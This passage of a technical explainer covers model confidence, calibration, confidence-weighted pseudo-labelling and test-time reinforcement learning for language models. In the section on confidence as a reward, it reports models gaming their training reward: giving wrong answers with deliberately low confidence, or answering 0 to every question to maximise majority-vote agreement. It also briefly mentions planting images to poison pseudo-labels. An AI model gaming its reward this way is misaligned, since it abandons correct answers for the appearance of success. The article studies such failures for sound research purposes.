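# Acting on Model Confidence: Down-Weighting Uncertain Training Data and Avoiding Risky Actions

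## Confidence, uncertainty and three ways to act on them

A machine-learning model turns an input into a prediction, such as a photograph into the label "pedestrian" or a question into an answer. Many models can also estimate the probability that the prediction is right. This estimate is the model's confidence, and high confidence means low uncertainty. A training program can give less weight to low-confidence examples, a planner can penalize actions with uncertain outcomes, and a controller can block an action when confidence is too low. Engineers have done this for years with image classifiers and robots, and they now do it with language models too.

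*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car whose camera network has low confidence about whether something is in the road. The car should then rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake. How well this works depends on how the confidence is calculated and how the car uses it.

### Noise and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or noise in the data, and collecting more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so it shrinks as data is added. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene. Aleatoric uncertainty rose along the edges of objects and for things far from the camera,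 where the picture holds too little information. In one image the network missed the footpath, and there the epistemic estimate rose while the aleatoric one did not. Training on more pictures of footpaths would probably fix that mistake, but the uncertainty at the edges would remain.

The line between noise and ignorance depends on the model, though. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the exact physical state of a coin could predict a toss better than chance, so uncertainty usually treated as noise would then count as ignorance. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) goes further and argues that researchers use these two terms to mean too many different things. It proposes starting from a decision, with a set of possible actions and a loss for each mistake,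 and defining uncertainty as the loss one still expects after choosing the best action. This definition gives the variance when the loss is squared error and the entropy when it is logarithmic. On this view, a robot's uncertainty depends on the decision it faces, so no single number is correct for every decision.

### Calibration and ranking

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with actual frequency: of a hundred predictions made at 0.8, eighty are right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

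ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model makes 50 predictions with 0.9 confidence and gets 40 right, and makes another 50 with 0.6 confidence and gets 30 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first group and zero in the second. The groups are the same size, so the calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.05, which is fairly low.

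Ranking is separate from calibration and concerns whether right predictions get higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers measure it with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The model above has 70 right and 30 wrong predictions, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right prediction has higher confidence in 800 pairs and ties in 1,000, so the AUROC is 1,300 out of 2,100, or 0.62, which is poor. Relabelling every 0.9 as 0.8 would make the calibration perfect but leave the AUROC at 0.62.

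Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe the extreme case of a model that assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that calibration and the ability to make this distinction correlate weakly or not at all across real language models, especially when the models state their confidence in words.

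Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, varies between networks. Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer image network with a 110-layer one on the same hundred-class task. The old network's average confidence matched its accuracy, while the deeper network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. Temperature scaling, a one-parameter correction fitted on held-out data, removed most of the miscalibration on most datasets.

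*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and requested a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% earns 0.1875. The two leading models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, while five models did worse than random guessing. The paper emphasizes that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, but that finding rests on a difference between the two leaders too small to show at three decimal places. The five models that did worse than random guessing are better evidence that an accurate model can be poorly calibrated, since several of them were reasonably accurate.

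In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, an audit by Sánchez (2026), GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro had almost the same average stated confidence on a chart-reading quiz, about 98%. GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 84%.

Down-weighting training data and blocking risky actions often require only that a model's confidence scores be in the right order. If the scores are all too high but correctly ordered, an engineer can raise the threshold to block the same actions that accurate scores would have blocked. Calibration matters when someone wants to read the threshold as an error rate or weigh the confidence score against the consequences of an error.

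### Where the estimates come from

The estimate that takes the least computation is the model's own output probability. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and passes the scores through the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2 for "person" and 0 for "not a person" become 0.88 and 0.12. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) warns against reading such a number as model confidence. Its example is a classifier whose raw score keeps rising outside the range of the training data. The softmax doesn't account for the lack of data there, so a point far from any training example gets probability 1.

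Having the network predict its own error does not help much either. As *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) explains, a network learns to output a variance only from points in the training set, so the variance reflects noise in that data and does not necessarily rise on unfamiliar inputs.

An ensemble estimates a model's ignorance by training several models on the same task and measuring how much they disagree. In the classical version, the bootstrap, each model trains on a dataset of the same size as the original, drawn from it with replacement. The models tend to agree where data is plentiful and diverge where it is thin, because every resample covers the plentiful regions. However, each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks perform worse without the rest. In *Simple and Scalable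 Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) found that resampling made their networks worse, and that it was enough to train every network on the full dataset with different random starting weights and a different shuffling order. They average the networks' predictions and recommend using five networks by default.

If each member also predicts a noise level, the ensemble's total variance splits in two:

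total variance = variance of the members' predictions (epistemic) + average of the members' predicted noise variances (aleatoric)

Suppose two networks estimate the distance to a kerb. If both predict 2 metres, with a noise standard deviation of half a metre, the total variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If one predicts 1.5 metres and the other 2.5, each with negligible noise, the total is again 0.25 but all of it is epistemic. The quality of this split depends on the ensemble. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the popular version, which uses entropy instead of variance, can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gaps in epistemic estimators, collects reports that the epistemic part can collapse as models grow and that the two parts are often correlated in practice.

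Dropout can serve as an ensemble while needing only one trained network instead of five. During training, dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step to discourage overfitting, and engineers normally turn dropout off afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on at prediction time and run the same input through the network many times. The prediction is the average of the runs, and the uncertainty is their spread plus a constant for noise. Kahn and colleagues note that this method tends to understate the uncertainty.

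We can estimate a language model's confidence in a similar way, without access to its internals, by asking it the same question several times and measuring what share of the answers agree. If four out of five samples give the same answer, the agreement score is 0.8. Agreement is harder to count in free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) therefore measures how much the answers vary in meaning rather than wording. The method targets wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample, so it misses a mistake that the model repeats every time.

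The last option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared this with agreement among sampled answers for three mid-sized open models on 17 tasks. A single stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in the sciences and 0.69 in the humanities. Agreement among eight samples reached 0.79, 0.76 and 0.71. Averaging the two signals over two samples gave 0.84, 0.80 and 0.75, better than either signal alone with eight, so the signals carry partly different information.

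### Reinforcement learning in brief

Many systems that act on uncertainty use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the standard terms. An agent observes a state, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its rule for picking actions is its policy, and the aim is to find a policy that earns the most reward over time. The value function estimates the total future reward from a state. The Q-function, written Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ just below 1.

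The agent cannot wait until the end of time to find out what an action was worth, so it trains each estimate on the next one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, η a small step size, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Take a current estimate of 10, a reward of −1, a best next value of 20, γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1. The target is −1 + 18 = 17, and the estimate moves from 10 to 10.7. But the 20 is itself an estimate. If the true figure is 5, the target should have been 3.5 and the estimate should have fallen to 9.35. An error in one state's value thus leaks into the states that lead to it, and the maximum favours whichever action has the most flattering error. (Textbooks call this bootstrapping too, which has nothing to do with resampled data.)

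### One robot, three uses

A delivery robot is driving along a pavement at dusk when its camera picks up a shape by the kerb that may be a person or a bin. Five networks estimate the probability that it is a person as 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.80. The average is 0.30 and the standard deviation, σ, is 0.29.

The robot saves the picture for training, and a person or another model labels it "bin". A confidence weight makes this example count for less. One current formula is w = 1/(1 + σ), which Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, apply to simulated experience when training robot controllers. Here it gives 0.78, so the example counts 78% as much as usual. This doesn't affect the robot's behaviour until the next version of the network. Aghabozorgi and colleagues prove that positive weights don't change the ideal solution, provided that the weight depends on the situation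 and not on how it turned out. But with limited data and an imperfect network, weights do change which examples have the most influence and how noisy the learning is.

An uncertainty penalty changes how the robot chooses a route. Suppose an on-time delivery straight past the shape earns 10 points, and the robot loses 20 if the shape is a person and it has to brake hard in front of them. Going straight is worth 10 − 0.30 × 20 = 4 on average, and a late but predictable detour is worth 3, so the robot goes straight. With a penalty of 5 points per unit of σ, going straight drops to 4 − 5 × 0.29 = 2.55, and the robot takes the detour. The average already accounts for the 30% chance of a person, and the penalty accounts for doubt about the 30% itself. Researchers use the term pessimism for valuing an option at the low end of its plausible range instead of at its average. A large enough reward can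 still outweigh the penalty. If the reward for punctuality rises from 10 to 12, going straight is worth 4.55 and the robot chooses it over the detour.

A confidence gate blocks any action whose confidence is below a threshold, however large the reward. Suppose the robot may move forward only if its confidence that the way is clear is at least 0.9. Its confidence is 0.70, so the gate blocks the move whether the parcel is worth 10 points or 10,000. The robot then uses a fallback, such as stopping or calling a human operator. The gate doesn't change how the planner scores actions, so if going straight still scores highest, the planner will propose it again a second later. The robot will stay where it is until its confidence reaches 0.9 or someone intervenes.

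The weight changes what the robot learns, the penalty changes how it ranks actions, and the gate limits which actions it can take. An engineer can use all three at once, and each can fail while the others work. The source of the uncertainty hardly matters for a gate, because the robot should avoid hitting a person whether the image is blurred or the person looks unfamiliar. It matters a lot for a weight, because a weight based on total uncertainty reduces the influence of two very different kinds of image. Images that are pure noise deserve little influence, but images on which the networks disagree because they have seen few similar examples may be the most instructive in the collection.

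### Three premises

The argument for acting on confidence needs three things to be true.

Uncertainty estimates only partly succeed at ranking a language model's wrong answers as more uncertain than its correct ones. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, which is well above chance but too low to reliably separate correct answers from errors. The estimates can also fail completely on inputs unlike the training data, where they would be most useful.

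*Acting on the uncertainty changes the outcome for the better.* Even an excellent uncertainty estimate can fail to improve the outcome. A penalty may never be large enough to change a choice, and a fallback may be no safer than the action it replaces, as when a robot stops in the middle of a crossing. A robot that drives slowly everywhere will also have fewer bad collisions, whether or not its uncertainty estimate is informative. To show that the estimate helped, an experiment has to compare acting on it with applying the same amount of caution regardless of the estimate.

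Caution is worthwhile only when it does less harm than it prevents. Suppose a gate chooses between an action and a fallback, where a wrong action causes a loss of h, the fallback causes a loss of f and a right action causes none. Acting at confidence c is then worthwhile only when (1 − c) × h is less than f. If a wrong action causes a loss of 20 and stopping causes a loss of 1, confidence must be above 0.95. This threshold works only if the model is well calibrated. If predictions made at 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, each one the gate lets through causes an average loss of 4, when stopping would have caused a loss of 1.

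When a model's confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well, avoiding errors means withholding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28% of them, and the share fell below 5% only at AUROCs of 0.95 or higher. Robotics involves the same tradeoff. Kahn and colleagues warn that overly optimistic estimates can lead to catastrophic failures, while overly pessimistic ones leave a robot "perpetually scared" and bad at its job.

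## Weighting the labels a model gives itself

Photographs, questions and recordings are cheap to collect but expensive to label by hand. Pseudo-labelling saves money by having a model label most of the data and then train on its own labels. Some of these pseudo-labels will be wrong, and the model's confidence can help identify which. A training program can then leave out low-confidence labels or give them less weight.

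### Thresholds and graded weights

In the basic procedure, an engineer first trains a classifier on the few images that have real labels. The classifier computes class probabilities for every unlabelled image, and the most probable class becomes that image's pseudo-label. The program gives each pseudo-label a weight that sets how much it counts in training, then trains the classifier on the real labels and pseudo-labels together. The process repeats with the new classifier producing the pseudo-labels.

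FixMatch, which Sohn and colleagues published in 2020, is the best-known version with a threshold. It makes a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled image, flipped or shifted by a few pixels, and computes the class probabilities for that copy. If the highest probability c is at least τ, typically 0.95, its class becomes the pseudo-label. FixMatch then distorts the same image heavily and trains the network to give the distorted copy the same label. Without the distortion there would be little to learn, because a network that already gives a label 97% probability has a loss of only 0.03 on it. For N unlabelled images the loss is

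L = −(1/N) Σ 1[cᵢ ≥ τ] × log p(ŷᵢ | distorted image i)

where ŷᵢ is the pseudo-label of image i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The program adds this to the ordinary loss on the labelled images.

A graded rule replaces the all-or-nothing bracket with a confidence weight between 0 and 1:

L = −(1/N) Σ wᵢ × log p(ŷᵢ | image i)

*Deep Metric Transfer for Label Propagation with Limited Annotated Data* (Liu, Wu et al., 2018) calculates w from the gap between the two highest probabilities. *CLS* (Yao, Shen et al., 2022) uses w = 1 − H/log C, where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the C classes. With this formula, a prediction of 99% against 1% gets a weight of 0.92, and 55% against 45% gets 0.007.

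SoftMatch (Chen et al., 2023) gives full weight to every image whose confidence c is above the current average μ. Below the average, the weight falls along a bell curve, w = exp(−(c − μ)²/2σ²), where σ is the spread of the confidence scores. With μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.1, an image at 0.7 gets a weight of 0.61 and an image at 0.5 gets 0.01. SoftMatch keeps updating μ and σ during training, so the confidence needed for full weight rises as the classifier grows more confident.

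These rules can disagree about which of two images is more doubtful. Suppose the probabilities for three classes are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 on one image and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 on another. The gap rule gives weights of 0.05 and 0.25, so the second image counts for more. The entropy rule gives 0.22 and 0.05, so the first does. If the probabilities are calibrated, both pseudo-labels have the same 50% chance of being right, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. (All these rules are for categories. Numerical targets such as distances need a different weight, based on their estimated variance.)

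### More labels or better labels

Suppose a classifier has labelled 1,000 photos of cats and dogs, and its confidence is calibrated. It is 97% confident about 400 photos, 80% about 300 and 60% about the other 300. The three groups then contain 388, 240 and 180 correct labels. With only two classes, the gap rule gives the groups weights of 0.94, 0.60 and 0.20.

| Rule | Total weight | Weight on right labels | Weight on wrong labels | Share right |
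|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.95 | 400 | 388 | 12 | 97% |
| Threshold at 0.75 | 700 | 628 | 72 | 90% |
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 808 | 192 | 81% |
| Gap between top two | 616 | 545 | 71 | 88% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.75 adds 240 right labels and 60 wrong ones. Whether that helps depends on how much harm a wrong label does, which the engineer usually doesn't know in advance.

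The graded weight does worse than the 0.75 threshold because it puts about as much weight on wrong labels and much less on right ones. In general, when confidence is calibrated, a well-placed threshold puts at least as much weight on right labels as any graded rule that puts the same weight on wrong ones. One argument for graded weights is that nobody knows where to place the threshold, and a bad guess does less harm with a graded weight. Yao and colleagues also argue that the network can still learn from low-confidence images that a threshold would discard.

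### Results on image benchmarks

Researchers mostly tested these rules on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and on CIFAR-100, which is the same size but has a hundred classes. They hid most of the training labels and measured the error rate on the test images.

Ishii (2021), in *Semi-supervised learning by selective training with pseudo labels via confidence estimation*, lists CIFAR-10 error rates for plain pseudo-labelling of 31.5% with 1,000 labels and 17.4% with 4,000. Ishii's own method, which drops every pseudo-label below 0.8 confidence, reached 7.1% and 5.8%. But it also changed how images are altered during training, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the threshold.

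Yao and colleagues collected error rates that show how much the image alterations matter. With 250 labels, plain pseudo-labelling without strong alterations had an error rate of 48.7%. Training on the 250 labelled images alone, with strong alterations but no pseudo-labels, gave 39.2%. FixMatch, which combines the two techniques, had an error rate of 5.2%, so neither technique explains the result by itself.

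The threshold does matter once the rest of the method is in place. When Ishii varied only the threshold, the error rate climbed steeply if it was too low, because more wrong labels got in. The training loss also dropped sharply just below the best threshold. Engineers can treat that drop as a warning sign, since a low training loss here can mean that the network is fitting its own wrong labels. Calibration also mattered. Ishii designed the image-mixing step to make confidence better calibrated, and replacing it with the standard version raised the error rate from 7.1% to 7.7%.

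Two experiments come close to isolating the effect of the graded weight. Yao and colleagues added their entropy weights to FixMatch and averaged four runs. *Improving Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning via Entropy-Weighted Confidence Integration of Anchor-Positive Pairs* (Nakayama and Okuda, 2026) starts from a related method that learns by comparing pairs of images and uses a fixed threshold to decide which images get a pseudo-label. It then adds back some of the images below the threshold, with a weight based on entropy. The table gives the error rates in per cent. The two methods used networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, so only the change within each experiment is meaningful.

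| Test | Real labels | FixMatch, threshold | FixMatch, weights | Pair method, threshold | Pair method, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 11.71 | 10.13 | 5.59 | 5.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5.15 | 5.11 | 5.29 | 5.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 4.27 | 4.18 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 48.19 | 47.57 | 54.87 | 53.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 27.27 | 26.63 | 35.56 | 35.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 22.67 | 22.25 | – | – |

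Nine of the ten changes are improvements, which suggests that the weights help a little, but most are tiny. The largest FixMatch gain, 1.58 points with 40 labels, is less than half the standard deviation of FixMatch across runs (3.44 points). Nakayama and Okuda leave repeats with other random seeds to future work. They switched their weights off for the last 56 of 256 training epochs because they reasoned that images still uncertain by then were probably noise.

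### Confirmation bias

A confidence weight only protects against mistakes that the model is unsure about. Suppose the classifier gives a photo of a dog a 96% probability of being a cat. The label passes a threshold of 0.95 and gets a weight of 0.92 under the gap rule. Training on it pushes the probability up, say to 98%, and on the next round the weight is 0.96. The mistake now counts for more, and the only new evidence for it is the model's own training. Researchers call this confirmation bias. It can happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause it by planting images in the unlabelled pool.

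The remedy is to use information that doesn't come from the same classifier. Liu and colleagues compared two sources of pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10 with 250 real labels, both of which spread the real labels to similar-looking images. When a network trained on the 250 labels measured the similarity, the final classifier had an error rate of 52.7%, against 58.4% with no pseudo-labels. When the similarity came from a network trained without labels to tell all the training images apart, the error rate was 28.7%. The weighting rule was the same, so the difference came from the quality of the labels.

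Yao and colleagues train two networks from different random starting points and have them exchange their most confident labels. The networks make somewhat different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. Yao and colleagues also train each network to rule out the class it rates least likely for an image, since that class is rarely the correct one. With 40 labels on CIFAR-10, the full system had an error rate of 8.2%, compared with 11.7% for FixMatch.

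Confidence weights reduced error more in this system than in FixMatch alone. Removing them raised the CIFAR-100 error rate by 2.3 points with 400 labels and by 0.6 points with 10,000, and the 0.6-point difference is larger than the variation between runs. The weights also determine which labels the two networks exchange, so some of this benefit may come from exchanging better labels.

### Classes that gain and classes that don't

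An average error rate can hide the fact that some classes gain much more than others. Zhu, Luo and Liu examined this in *The Rich Get Richer* (2021), using a measure called the benefit ratio:

benefit ratio = (accuracy with pseudo-labels − accuracy without) / (accuracy with all true labels − accuracy without)

The benefit ratio measures how much of the possible improvement a group of examples received. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of cars before pseudo-labelling and 97% afterwards, and would recognise 98% if every image had a true label. The cars' benefit ratio is 7/8, or 0.88. If cats go from 50% to 55%, and could reach 90% with true labels, their ratio is 5/40, or 0.13. In image and text classification, Zhu and colleagues found that groups the model already handled well gained the most, and some groups it handled badly ended up worse than before.

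A single threshold contributes to the problem. If the classifier is rarely confident about cats, few cat images pass the threshold, so the classifier gets little new training on cats. The cat labels that do pass are also more likely to be wrong if the classifier confuses cats with dogs.

FlexMatch, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, sets a separate threshold for each class. In its simplest form, the program counts the confident predictions for each class, divides each count by the largest one, and multiplies the result by the usual threshold. If 800 images pass as cars and 400 as cats, the car threshold stays at 0.95 and the cat threshold drops to 0.475. The lower threshold lets in more cat images, but it also lets in more wrong labels, in the class where the classifier makes the most mistakes. The rule also assumes that the classes are about equally common. If cats are rare in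 the unlabelled data, a low count doesn't mean that the classifier has trouble with them.

### Language models that train on their own majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies pseudo-labelling to language models. The model answers an unlabelled question many times, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 if it does not. The training program then makes well-rewarded answers more likely. It usually does so with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward r with the others for the same question:

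advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gives "12" five times and "15" three times. If an answer earns a reward of 1 for matching the majority and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each "12" then gets an advantage of +0.77, which makes that answer more likely, and each "15" gets −1.29, which makes it less likely. If all eight answers agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

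This formula doesn't protect the model from weak majorities. If two of the eight answers agree and the other six are scattered, those two get +1.73 each. If seven agree, they get +0.38 each. The absolute values of all eight advantages add up to 6.9 for the weak majority and 5.3 for the strong one, so the more doubtful label has more influence on training.

*Multiplying by agreement.* The simplest correction is to weight each question by how much the model's answers agree. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AQA-TTRL*, trained a model to answer questions about audio recordings and multiplied each advantage by exp(agreement), where agreement is the share of 64 sampled answers that match the majority. In the example above, the totals become 8.9 for the weak majority and 12.7 for the strong one, which reverses their order. The correction is mild because the weight ranges only from 1 to 2.72,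 so even a very doubtful question keeps more than a third of the weight of a unanimous one.

This is also the cleanest test of a confidence weight in TTRL, because Zhang and colleagues tried the weight without their other changes. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.4% on four test sets before training. Unweighted TTRL raised this to 67.5%, and adding the weight raised it to 68.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from training on majority answers rather than from the weight. With the weight, scores rose by 2.7 points on one set and 0.4 on another, and fell slightly on the other two. Agreement predicted accuracy well on the three sets with public answers, so an uninformative confidence estimate doesn't explain the small gain.

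*Checking or skipping doubtful questions.* Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, sort questions into three zones by how much the model's answers agree. When agreement is high or moderate, the program uses the majority answer as the label. When agreement is low, the same model checks each leading answer several times, and the program picks the answer with the most votes among those that pass more than half of their checks. If none passes, it skips the question. Checking improved label accuracy by up to about 5 points at low agreement but hardly at all at moderate agreement, so the program doesn't check answers there.

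On six sets of mathematics and science questions, this method raised average accuracy from 32.7% under plain TTRL to 42.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 38.2% to 44.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on true answers gave 45.6% and 50.6%. The gains are much larger than those from the agreement weight, but the method also rewards answers of unusual length, to keep the model's solutions varied, and trains for at least one success in several attempts. Lack of variety was a weakness of plain TTRL, which reduced the share of questions the smaller model answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts from 63.3% to 51.3%. Li and colleagues raised this share to 70.0%, so some of their accuracy gain may have come from greater variety rather than the handling of doubtful labels.

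*Obtaining true answers.* In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) obtain the true answers to 20% of the questions and try to choose the questions where this will help most, because some wrong pseudo-labels do more harm than others. In the example with five answers of "12" and three of "15", suppose the right answer is 15. The true advantages are then −0.77 for each "12" and +1.29 for each "15", which are the advantages the model trained on with their signs reversed. If the right answer is 20, which the model never gave, the true advantages are all zero. Training on "12" is still a mistake, but correcting it gives the model no right answer to reinforce. A true answer therefore helps most when the right answer is already among the model's minority answers.

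CARE uses two small classifiers that take as input the model's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and how those answers are divided. One classifier estimates the probability that the majority answer is right. CARE keeps the most reliable 10% to 25% of questions, uses the majority answer as the label, and multiplies the advantages for those questions by that probability. For the remaining questions, the other classifier predicts how much a true answer would change the advantages, and CARE obtains true answers where the predicted change is largest. It drops the rest, more than half of the questions.

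On six mathematics tests, CARE averaged 25.7% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 37.1% with a 4-billion one and 43.6% with an 8-billion one. Plain TTRL averaged 23.2%, 32.0% and 36.5%, and training on true answers to every question averaged 26.7%, 41.1% and 44.6%. Buying some true answers doesn't by itself explain CARE's improvement. When Wang and colleagues bought true answers for a random 20% of questions and used majority answers for the rest, the scores were 22.9%, 32.2% and 35.5%, no better overall than plain TTRL. Training on only the random 20% worked better, so dropping bad labels seems to be a large part of CARE's success. How much the weight itself contributes is unknown, because no experiment removed only the weight.

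Wang and colleagues also tested how well down-weighting would work with a perfect confidence estimate. They used the true answers to find the wrong majority labels and reduced the weight of those questions almost to zero. In most of their models, this worked about as well as training on true answers throughout. Down-weighting can work when the wrong labels are known, so the main limit on these methods is the quality of the confidence estimate.

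A few true labels can also be used to train a separate checker. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) used 200 solved mathematics problems to train a copy of a small language model to judge whether a solution is right. The original model then attempted 100,000 unsolved problems, and a threshold on the checker's entropy left 2,911 solutions for training. Accuracy rose from 26.6% with the 200 labels alone to 30.1%, close to the 30.6% achieved with 3,000 labels. With only 500 test problems, chance alone can shift a score by about 2 points. The method also needed another 500 labelled problems to decide when to stop training.

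### When confidence becomes the reward

A confidence weight changes how much a label counts. Confidence can also be the reward itself, in which case the model can increase its reward just by becoming more confident, even if its answers don't improve.

When true answers are available, a model's confidence can safely supplement them. *CONFCLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards a right answer with +s and a wrong one with −s, where s is the model's average confidence in the words it wrote, so the most confident mistakes get the largest penalties. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 64.3% accuracy, compared with 63.1% using ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

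Weighting rewards by confidence can still train a model to give wrong answers with low confidence. Suppose a model gets a hard question wrong three times, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The rewards are −0.9, −0.8 and −0.4, with an average of −0.7, so the answer at 0.4 is above average and training makes it more likely. In one test the model soon learned to give only wrong answers, with very low confidence. Zhang and colleagues prevented this by treating any confidence below 0.8 as 0.8, so lowering confidence further doesn't reduce the penalty for a wrong answer.

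Without true answers, nothing in the reward favours being right. In TTRL the average reward for a question equals the share of answers that agree with the majority, so a model can earn the maximum by giving the same answer every time. An agreement weight doesn't change this, because it only scales the advantages. A reward called self-certainty dispenses with labels altogether. At each word, it measures how far the model's probabilities for the next word are from uniform, and then averages over the whole answer:

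self-certainty = average over words of KL(uniform ‖ model's probabilities)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With a vocabulary of two words, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a divergence of 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. The reward keeps growing as the model approaches certainty, and the formula doesn't include the right answer.

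Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested both rewards on models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1,024 training questions in mathematics or science. Majority voting worked only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was trained on an extra trillion words and symbols of mathematical text. Self-certainty made performance collapse in every setting, including with that model, which collapsed after about 200 steps.

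One of the failures shows how a model can exploit the majority reward. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was giving 0 as the final answer to unrelated questions. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in some water, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams but then answered 0. It got the full reward because all of its attempts gave the same answer.

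A short training run can miss this kind of collapse. The audio experiment by Zhang and colleagues stopped after 500 steps at most, and Wang and colleagues aimed to maximise the score of the best version saved during training. Stopping at the right moment is sensible, but choosing that moment requires some true answers, which this kind of training was meant to work without.

Wrong labels alone don't seem to explain the collapse. Rahman and colleagues also trained models on answer keys in which they had replaced some of the right answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong, while Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong. But those wrong answers stayed fixed during training, whereas majority labels change with the model, so a mistake that becomes more common can become the label for more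 questions. Wang and colleagues observed this directly, as the accuracy of the majority labels kept falling before the model's performance dropped.

Preparing the model better can prevent the failure, at least in the one case Rahman and colleagues tested. They further trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of mathematical text, then on about 43,500 problems with fully worked reasoning. After that, training on majority answers improved its mathematics scores. When they used the same text and problems, but with final solutions and no reasoning, training on majority answers still failed.

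## Weighting noisy targets by their estimated variance

A numerical training target, such as a distance or a future reward, can be off by a little or a lot, whereas a pseudo-label is either right or wrong. The target's variance measures how far off it tends to be. Statisticians give less weight to measurements with larger variance, and researchers have applied this rule to neural networks and robot controllers. It often helps, but it can also cause a network to learn too little from hard examples or fail to account for rare disasters.

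### Averaging two measurements

Suppose a robot measures its distance from a wall with a laser, which reads 10 metres, and a sonar, which reads 13. The laser's error has a variance of 1 and the sonar's has a variance of 4. The robot averages the readings, with a share w for the laser and 1 − w for the sonar. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is

variance = w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 4

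The derivative is 2w − 8(1 − w), which is zero at w = 0.8. The laser gets four times the sonar's weight because its variance is a quarter as large. With any number of measurements, the best weights are proportional to 1/σ², where σ² is each measurement's variance. Here the weighted average is 10.6 metres, with a variance of 0.8. A plain average gives 11.5 metres with a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the laser alone.

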